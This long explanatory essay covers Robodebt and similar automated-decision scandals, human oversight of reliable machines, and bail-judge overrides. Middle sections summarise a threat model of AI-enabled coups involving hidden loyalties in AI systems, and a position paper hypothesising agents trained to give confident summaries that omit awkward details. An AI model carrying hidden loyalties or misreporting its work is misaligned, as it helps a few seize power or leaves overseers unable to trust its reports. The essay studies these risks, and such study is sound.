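Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings.

For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it picked out about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after these checks.

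Robodebt kept the comparison but dropped most of the investigation:

1. Software compares the income an employer reported, often for a whole year, with what the recipient declared.
2. If the figures differ, a letter tells the recipient to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient doesn't reply, can't explain the difference or agrees with the employer's total, the software spreads that total evenly over the fortnights in the period.
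4. If the averaged income in any fortnight is high enough to reduce the person's benefits, the software records an overpayment.
5. The department demands the money, often with a 10% penalty. It can deduct the debt from current benefits, take tax refunds or send debt collectors.

The department planned 866,857 of these reviews for three financial years, about 14 times as many as its officers had carried out for the same years. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

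The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt itself. To reach that figure, it treated hundreds of thousands of discrepancies as debts. The Commission thought officers had probably already found most of the overpaid money by reviewing the worst files.

### How averaging invents a debt

Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefits for the next 13. In this simplified example, benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

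| | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Not claimed | Claimed |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Correct reduction in benefits | Does not apply | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | Does not apply | A$200 |

She correctly declared that she earned nothing while on benefits, so she owes nothing. But her employer reported A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of (500 − 100) × 0.5 = A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$2,600. A 10% penalty brings the total to A$2,860.

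Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned A$500 every fortnight. It gives the wrong answer for people who work part of the year or whose hours change, including many people on benefits. A compliance officer who saw this woman's payslips would have found the mistake in minutes.

### Moving the burden of proof

Under Robodebt, the person accused of owing money had to find the error. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Its website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months, but the letters could ask about income from five years earlier, and some employers had since gone out of business.

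Other people never saw the letters, because the department had sent them to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department should have expected averaging to decide most cases. A failure to reply is poor evidence of a debt, since the person may never have seen the letter.

Replying could also be risky. Some people confirmed the annual total because it was correct, without being warned that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so even people with all their payslips might not have known what to disprove.

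This saved the department staff time, but it gave the work to people who were worse placed to do it. A former employee could only ask an employer for records that an officer could compel it to hand over. Staff involvement alone did not solve the problem, because the protection in the older process had come from the officer's investigation. In a manual version of the scheme in 2015, employees handled the cases but still used the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied.

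### Warnings that did not stop the letters

Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a draft e-mail in which an official named Kimber wrote that the proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income". Someone later toned down the wording. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and wrongly stated that the scheme needed no new legislation.

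Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, began raising concerns about the averaged debts with her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016. She warned that the government was "stealing" from the most vulnerable people, according to The Canberra Times, and retired in mid-2017 after nobody acted on her warnings. Under the older process, an officer who doubted a debt could investigate further and decide not to raise it, but once most debts went through the online system, an officer's objection did not stop the letters.

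Some staff took part in the scheme even though they believed it was unlawful. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions from frontline workers who said that they and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal.

Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases as directed but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to learn about them. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice also concluded that the averaging was unlawful, but the department responsible for welfare policy never had it finalised. The government stopped raising debts solely by averaging in November 2019,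 after two Federal Court cases and advice from its Solicitor-General.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior official, intentionally misled officers at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It also found that Serena Wilson, another senior official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, though she had e-mailed her own concerns about averaging during the planning. The investigation found no corrupt conduct by the other four people referred to it.

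People designed Robodebt, defended it and hid the legal doubts about it. Automation mattered because it let them apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people without having to persuade a compliance officer that each debt was real.

### Repayment, through 2026 and beyond

Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission put the refunds at A$746 million. The judge also noted many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt.

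Refunds did not compensate people for their distress or lost time. A first class action settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. Claimants appealed against that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, as Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. That averages A$3,800 each, before a A$35 million payment to the company that funded the case.

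Robodebt compensation is still arriving slowly. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments, while people who chose an individual assessment will start receiving money in mid-2028. The government also had to plan legal changes so that the payments wouldn't count as income and reduce people's benefits, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

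The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government services, a clear path to review, and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) argued that nothing had changed on the legal framework or on a proposed body to audit automated decisions. It added that in some current programs, a reviewer can't replace the system's decision and can only order the system to decide again.

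Terry Carney, a law professor whose criticisms of averaging influenced a tribunal ruling, is somewhat more positive about the reforms. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons that governments create such schemes.

### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's MiDAS seems to have made a very similar mistake. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants alleged that the software spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so wages from before someone lost a job could appear to overlap with unemployment benefits paid afterwards. In both systems, an unanswered inquiry could lead to a debt.

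The consequences in Michigan were harsher for each person because the agency alleged fraud, which carried a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. An invented overpayment of $2,600 could become a demand for $13,000, before interest. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year.

Tens of thousands of parents suffered from the Dutch tax authority's decisions on childcare allowances, even though officials took part in many of them. For more than a decade, ending in 2019, the authority wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters or demanded very large repayments for small mistakes. It interpreted the law to mean that a parent who received €10,000 and could not prove they had paid €200 of their own share might have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this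 approach until October 2019.

From 2013 the authority also used software that scored applications for risk and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the software treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The officials knew only that an application had received a high score, not why, so they had a poor basis for reviewing it independently.

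Officials mostly followed the harsh repayment rule, which better software would not have fixed. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

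### Denying insurance claims in batches

An organisation can also keep a professional's signature while removing nearly all of the professional's work. In 2023 ProPublica journalists Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong investigated PXDX, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. The software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna considered the test or treatment justified. If it wasn't, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could deny it along with many others without opening the patient's file.

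Company records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending three minutes on each claim would have taken 15,000 hours. One former Cigna doctor told journalists that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

When Cigna considered adding one test to the system, it estimated that about 5% of patients would appeal a denial. If that rate applied to all 300,000 denials, 285,000 would go unchallenged, whether or not they were correct.

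Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was a simple way to match codes, did not use AI, and helped pay doctors faster for common, relatively cheap procedures. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not prevent anyone from receiving care. But a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill.

The 1.2-second review time does not show how many denials were wrong. Most of them may have been right if a mismatch between codes is enough to justify a denial, but then the doctor's signature adds almost nothing. Any denial that requires medical judgment about the patient needs far more than 1.2 seconds.

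### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Caseworkers can limit abuse of power as well as correct errors. A government that wants to take money unlawfully from hundreds of thousands of people normally needs many employees to help, and some may refuse, work slowly or tell a journalist. The same is true of a leader who wants to arrest opponents or close a parliament, where the stakes are much higher.

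Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They point out that people who seize power have historically needed cooperation from soldiers and officials. If AI systems could do that work, a small group might no longer need it. They are particularly concerned about three possibilities:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
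- Developers or others could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, which would then spread through the government and armed forces.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it for weapons development, cyberattacks or planning.

South Korea provides a recent example of this check. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had received orders to drag lawmakers out, but the troops did not do so. Within hours, 190 lawmakers met and voted to end martial law. The troops' reluctance was only part of the reason the attempt failed, because citizens and parliamentary staff also obstructed them.

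An unlawful order is less likely to be carried out when it needs more people who each decide independently whether to obey. Suppose an order needs ten officers, and the leader cannot replace any of them in time. If each has a 90% chance of obeying, independently of the others, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If ten copies of the same AI system do those jobs, and the system also has a 90% chance of obeying but every copy always makes the same choice, the chance that all ten obey is 90%.

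### How often people refuse

People often obey orders that they should refuse. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants followed instructions to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest setting. In a less dramatic example, some Robodebt staff recovered debts they thought were illegal. Fear of losing a job or pension, and loyalty to colleagues, can make it hard to refuse.

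A leader can also replace someone who refuses an order. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and the army carried out the operation under other commanders.

But refusal can spread. In a later version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 real participants then went all the way. So the ten officers in the calculation are not fully independent. An early refusal may make the others more likely to refuse, and early obedience may make them less likely to. Leaders also have to guess beforehand who will obey, which may deter some from giving the order.

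Refusal does not always protect the public. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the US Supreme Court had ruled that same-sex couples could marry. Officials can obstruct lawful policies out of prejudice or self-interest, and it is a serious problem when a government can't get its officials to carry out the law. The case for keeping people who can refuse is that a government nobody can obstruct is more dangerous than one whose officials sometimes obstruct it for bad reasons.

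### Building systems that refuse

AI systems could also provide a check by refusing unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems not to help with coups, have outsiders audit them for hidden loyalties, and make sure that no small group controls all of a country's military AI. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

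In some respects, a machine might be better than a person at refusing, because it has no family to threaten or pension to lose. If training made it refuse the order in the earlier example 99% of the time, all ten copies would obey in only 1% of cases, compared with 35% for the human officers.

However, one successful change to the system could make every copy obey. A leader who controls the training can remove the restriction much faster than anyone could retrain an entire officer corps. A government may also object to a supplier's limits for legitimate reasons, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. Keeping people in some essential roles and dividing control of the AI among several institutions would make the check less dependent on one company or office.

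It can also be hard to tell when an order is unlawful. Suppose an AI system had been sending the Robodebt letters in mid-2017. It might have found an internal legal opinion supporting averaging and an Ombudsman's report that the system was consistent with the law. Unless it also had the contrary advice from 2014 and the unpublished tribunal rulings, it would probably have sent the letters. It might have done better if its designers had asked it to report any debt that rested on averaging alone, because such debts are much easier to recognise than illegality.

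### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making people should voluntarily hand over. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent AI. The article quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

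The argument for handing decisions to machines resembles the one for self-driving cars. If the machine causes fewer deaths, requiring a human driver means more people die. Critics worry that accepting this argument in one area after another could leave people with little control over society. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people should have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

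Some people expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation the "silent consensus". *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), an article in The Harvard Crimson, describes a Harvard lecture in which Ball said that people in the industry share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, and urged the audience to reject the consensus. Ball later published the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were personal.

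Amodei replied on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. As Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that efficiency did not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they were building. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it.

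Five days later Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei's public position is fairly close to theirs, since both favour more automation under human control, but the harder disagreement is over which decisions people should keep.

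Amodei's distinction helps with a self-driving car but is less clear for government work. Calculating one person's welfare debt looks like a task, but calculating hundreds of thousands of debts and collecting the money unless people can prove the result wrong is a way of governing. An agency could automate each step just to save money and still end up with no official who could refuse to send the debt letters.

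## Why people monitor reliable machines badly

When an agency automates its decisions but keeps some caseworkers to check them, their job changes from investigating claims to watching for the few that the software gets wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s. People are bad at it for several reasons, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

### Bainbridge's argument

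The classic account is Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was mainly concerned with process industries, where engineers had automated routine control and left a person to deal with anything abnormal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator gets whatever is left, including the rare and difficult cases.
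2. Those cases take skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After long enough watching a machine, the experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one.
3. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.
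4. Until then, the operator has to watch a system on which very little happens, which people can't do well for more than about half an hour.
5. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Engineers often automate a decision because a computer makes it faster or better than a person. Even an alert operator then can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if people's judgment wasn't good enough to make the decision, it probably isn't good enough to approve it.

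Much of this reasoning came from experience of industrial plants, and only a few experiments supported it. It implies that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. The Army did the opposite with its Patriot crews. Bainbridge suggested giving operators time at the manual controls each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impossible. If shutting down is cheap and simple, the system should do it automatically. If a failure would unfold within seconds and no automatic response is reliable enough, Bainbridge thought nobody should build the plant unless they could accept the consequences of that failure.

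### Watching for something that rarely happens

The half-hour limit comes from research that Norman Mackworth began for the Royal Air Force. During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more signals the longer they watched.

Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved around a blank dial, one step a second. Participants had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of the steps. Some watched for an hour or two without stopping, while others watched for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

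*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that accuracy in Mackworth's vigilance experiments fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. A break restored it fully. Telling some participants to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone made no difference, but a telephone call encouraging people to try harder produced a sharp improvement. The call may have worked because it interrupted them, since breaks and feedback on performance also helped.

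Researchers still disagree about what declines. In signal detection terms, a person may become less sensitive to the signal or more reluctant to report it. The National Research Council chapter concludes that people often become more reluctant, perhaps because they learn how rare the signals are, and that sensitivity falls mainly in very demanding tasks. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, adds that people may stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. The difference matters to an agency because a caseworker who has become too reluctant to object may only need a reminder of the consequences of a missed error, while one who has stopped reading needs a break.

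People also detect a smaller share of signals when events come faster, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same. So if an agency doubles the number of letters each caseworker checks per hour, caseworkers may catch a smaller share of the errors.

The half-hour limit does not always apply, though. In experiments by the psychologist Jack Adams and colleagues, people watched complicated displays on which a signal could come from any of 6 to 36 places. Their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although they missed some signals throughout.

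### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Mackworth's participants had no machine to help them. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) examined what happens when people have such help and it fails. In four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator, 40 participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

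After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation behaved consistently were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. In a later review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put this group's detection rate at 33%, compared with 82% for the people whose automation kept changing. Psychologists use the term "complacency" for this reduced checking of a machine that behaves consistently.

When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people detected them very efficiently under either arrangement. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other tasks. It looks more like a decision to attend to the work the machine isn't doing than like laziness.

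In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, keeping a target centred with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

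The aid worked properly on 88 of the 100 events, stayed silent on six that needed a response, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The figures in its bottom two rows are partly calculated from the reported errors and totals.

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
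| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students without the aid have full marks in the third row because they received no wrong instructions to follow. Those with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12. They did better overall because every mistake counted the same. If each mistake on those 12 events had done twice as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the aid would have made the results slightly worse.

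In a clear example of automation bias, the students followed about four of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. They did not think the aid was infallible. On average, they guessed that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%.

A follow-up experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction or telling students that they had to verify every one. Explaining the two errors and how to avoid them reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on missed events. Students with nothing at stake may be less careful than professionals, though Skitka reports that the problem persisted among pilots in a related simulator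 study. An agency that adds a second signature or a "please check carefully" banner will probably see little improvement.

### Taking back control

A person who notices that the machine has failed still has to understand the situation well enough to act. Psychologists call this understanding "situation awareness", which includes perceiving what is there, knowing what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

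In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions for a car trip with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Then the system failed and they had to decide alone. Those who had been relying on it had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide. They still knew the basic facts but understood less about what those facts meant for the trip. People who had kept some control over the decisions lost less situation awareness.

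Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working something out to passively receiving it. If so, putting more information on the screen won't help much. For example, a caseworker who takes over a disputed debt case after a year of automatic letters can read every letter and still not understand why the claimant stopped replying.

Automation doesn't always reduce awareness. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people perform a control task while a computer took over different parts of it. People had higher situation awareness when the computer selected among the options, though their performance improved only slightly. Letting the computer carry out the actions improved performance most while the automation worked, but people recovered less well when it failed. This suggests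 that people need to understand the situation and keep practising the actions.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments on the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does and how far it goes towards acting. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it also reduced people's situation awareness and made them perform worse when the automation failed.

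The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the Michigan example, this is the difference between telling a caseworker that two wage figures don't match and recommending that the agency demand repayment. Eighteen experiments are not many for locating this boundary, especially as they used different tasks. But the finding is a reason for designers to limit automation to analysis when failures are serious and a person will have to deal with them.

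### Losing the skill

Bainbridge's claim that skills fade is hard to test, because testing it means following people at work for months. The best-known recent attempt concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel through a camera. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI tools now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

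Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using such a tool. They compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

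If AI caused the whole drop, doctors who used it missed adenomas in about six more patients in every hundred when working without it. But the study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed, or something else may have changed at the centres over those months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the centres carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies after the tool arrived, counting those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors would also find fewer adenomas. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without it a few months earlier. A loss of skill might explain part of that, but so might a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas.

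The Polish study was the only direct evidence of lost skill that the 2026 review found, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, also describes the evidence as scarce. Beginners may even show the opposite effect. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. Their study covered only six doctors and looked back at existing records, so it is weaker than the Polish one. It is plausible that beginners learn from a tool that points out what they have overlooked, while experts mostly learn to wait for the tool to point things out.

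### Different problems need different remedies

The table separates these problems, which people often group together as "over-reliance", because they need different remedies. For example, a rest break won't help a caseworker who has forgotten how to calculate a benefit.

| Problem | What it looks like in a caseworker | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Stops opening files because the last 200 were fine | Breaks, fewer competing tasks, feedback on missed errors |
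| Automation bias | Opens the file, sees "overpaid" and doesn't look at the payslips | Making a judgment before seeing the machine's, learning its typical errors |
| Loss of situation awareness | Takes over a dispute without understanding how it developed | Keeping part of the work, having time to catch up |
| Loss of skill | Can no longer work out the benefit by hand | Regular cases without the machine |

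The categories overlap. Skitka, for example, counts failing to notice an event as automation bias, while other psychologists would call it complacency. One problem can also cause another, since a person who never opens the files will eventually forget how to read them.

### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. It is a position paper, so it argues from other people's research. Its central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer".

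An agent produces plans, messages and actions faster than its user can read them. The user also has their own work to do while keeping track of the agent's goal, what it has done and what might go wrong next. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people in this position get tired, approve requests out of habit and rely on shortcuts. Over time they lose the knowledge of the task they need to spot mistakes, which makes them least able to step in when intervention matters most.

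There is fairly direct evidence that reviewers take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The programmers also became distant from the code they had to review and struggled to fix even simple problems.

There is less evidence that overseeing agents causes a lasting decline in ability. Much of the evidence cited comes from people who used AI to do their own writing, coding or medical work, which may differ from supervising an agent. One study recorded weaker connections between brain regions when people wrote essays with a language model. That could just mean they put less effort into the essay, and it doesn't show that they had become less able to write one. A good test would measure how many planted errors overseers caught at the start and again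 after several months, and compare them with a similar group who had done the work themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues also infer that bad oversight could lead to worse oversight. Companies may treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well, and train later versions on them. If tired people approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce confident summaries and leave out awkward details. Those agents would be harder to oversee, so people would approve even more carelessly. Each step is plausible, and language models trained on people's ratings do tend to flatter them. But the paper presents this loop as a possibility and gives no case of an agent that developed this way.

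One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to treat search results with some caution. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to approve an action partway through a long plan. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Their reply explains why the job is harder, but not why people wouldn't get better at it with practice.

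The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include doing some of the work without AI, rotating people between tasks, and planting known errors to see whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge had warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An organisation can partly avoid this loss of trust by telling the reviewer straight away that an error was planted, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays. Vigilance research also gives some support for planting errors, since people who trained with frequent signals later detected more of them even when signals became rare. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge another drawback: planted errors and records of how long people spend on each review are a form of workplace surveillance. A manager could easily use them to judge staff instead of to decide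 when someone needs a rest.

### When the monitor is not to blame

Checking less can be the right response to a reliable machine. In the earlier repayment-letter example, review was not worth its cost if fewer than about one letter in 316 was wrong. Below that error rate, a caseworker who stopped reading every letter would, though without telling anyone, be making the same choice as a sensible manager.

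The psychologist Neville Moray argued that nobody can call a monitor complacent without first working out how often they should have looked. In Skitka's experiment, a gauge that went into the red returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, so someone who glanced at the gauges every 17 seconds would catch about 59% of those events. Looking that often is arguably not neglectful for someone who is also steering with a joystick. Students with the aid caught close to the same share of events when it was silent, though the comparison is rough because some of those events were on the map.

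Following a wrong instruction is harder to defend, because the aid had just indicated which gauge to look at and the student could have checked it in a moment. Still, the instructions were usually right, and the student had other things to do.

What is reasonable for the monitor may still be unacceptable to the people a missed failure would harm. In that case, an automatic limit, a separate alarm, or a job that leaves enough time for the important checks would be a better solution than telling the monitor to concentrate.

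Poor design causes some errors that look like inattention. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about why users make errors with computer support. Organisations then respond with more training or stricter procedures, which address only some of the causes.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that engineers treat people's variability as a defect to be removed, when complicated systems often work only because people adapt to what the designers did not foresee. In one hospital, the screens for monitoring patients during heart surgery were so badly suited to the job that technicians had to reconfigure them before each operation, and staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. A study that counted only human errors would not have recorded this work.

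Their main example of misplaced blame is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. New software could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor. Boeing had insisted that pilots who already flew older 737s needed no extra simulator training, and before the first crash it had not told them the software existed. More vigilance would not have given those pilots a correct understanding of what the plane was doing.

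Yet a different crew had faced the same fault in the same plane the day before the first crash. They switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot who was in the cockpit. People can sometimes compensate for a bad design, but Boeing had left it to luck whether someone on board would know how.

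## Whether human overrides improve decisions

An inattentive reviewer can still improve a machine's decisions if the few they override are mostly mistakes, and an attentive reviewer can make the decisions worse by overriding correct ones. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of whether review helps.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 of them right. A reviewer then reverses 50.

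| Which decisions the reviewer reverses | Wrong decisions left | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of the machine's errors | 50 | 95% |
| 50 at random | 140 | 86% |
| 50 that were right | 150 | 85% |

The reviewer agrees with the machine 95% of the time in every row. If all mistakes are equally harmful, overriding raises accuracy only when more than half of the overrides are right. This is hard to achieve when the machine is right 90% of the time, because a random override would be right only 10% of the time. If some mistakes are more harmful than others, the review inequality applies instead.

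Outside a laboratory, it is often hard to find out which overrides were right. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court.

### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this problem for judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. The law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again. An algorithm scores these risks from facts such as the defendant's age and criminal record, then recommends release or detention. The judge can overrule the recommendation for any reason.

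The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of the recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

Defendants released by a lenient judge will usually commit more misconduct than those released by a strict one, even if both judges are equally good at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If the judge's decisions led to more misconduct than that, the judge had chosen the wrong people to release, however lenient they were.

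Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The behavior of the people they released gave a good idea of how such defendants behave when free, and the economists extrapolated from it to the full group.

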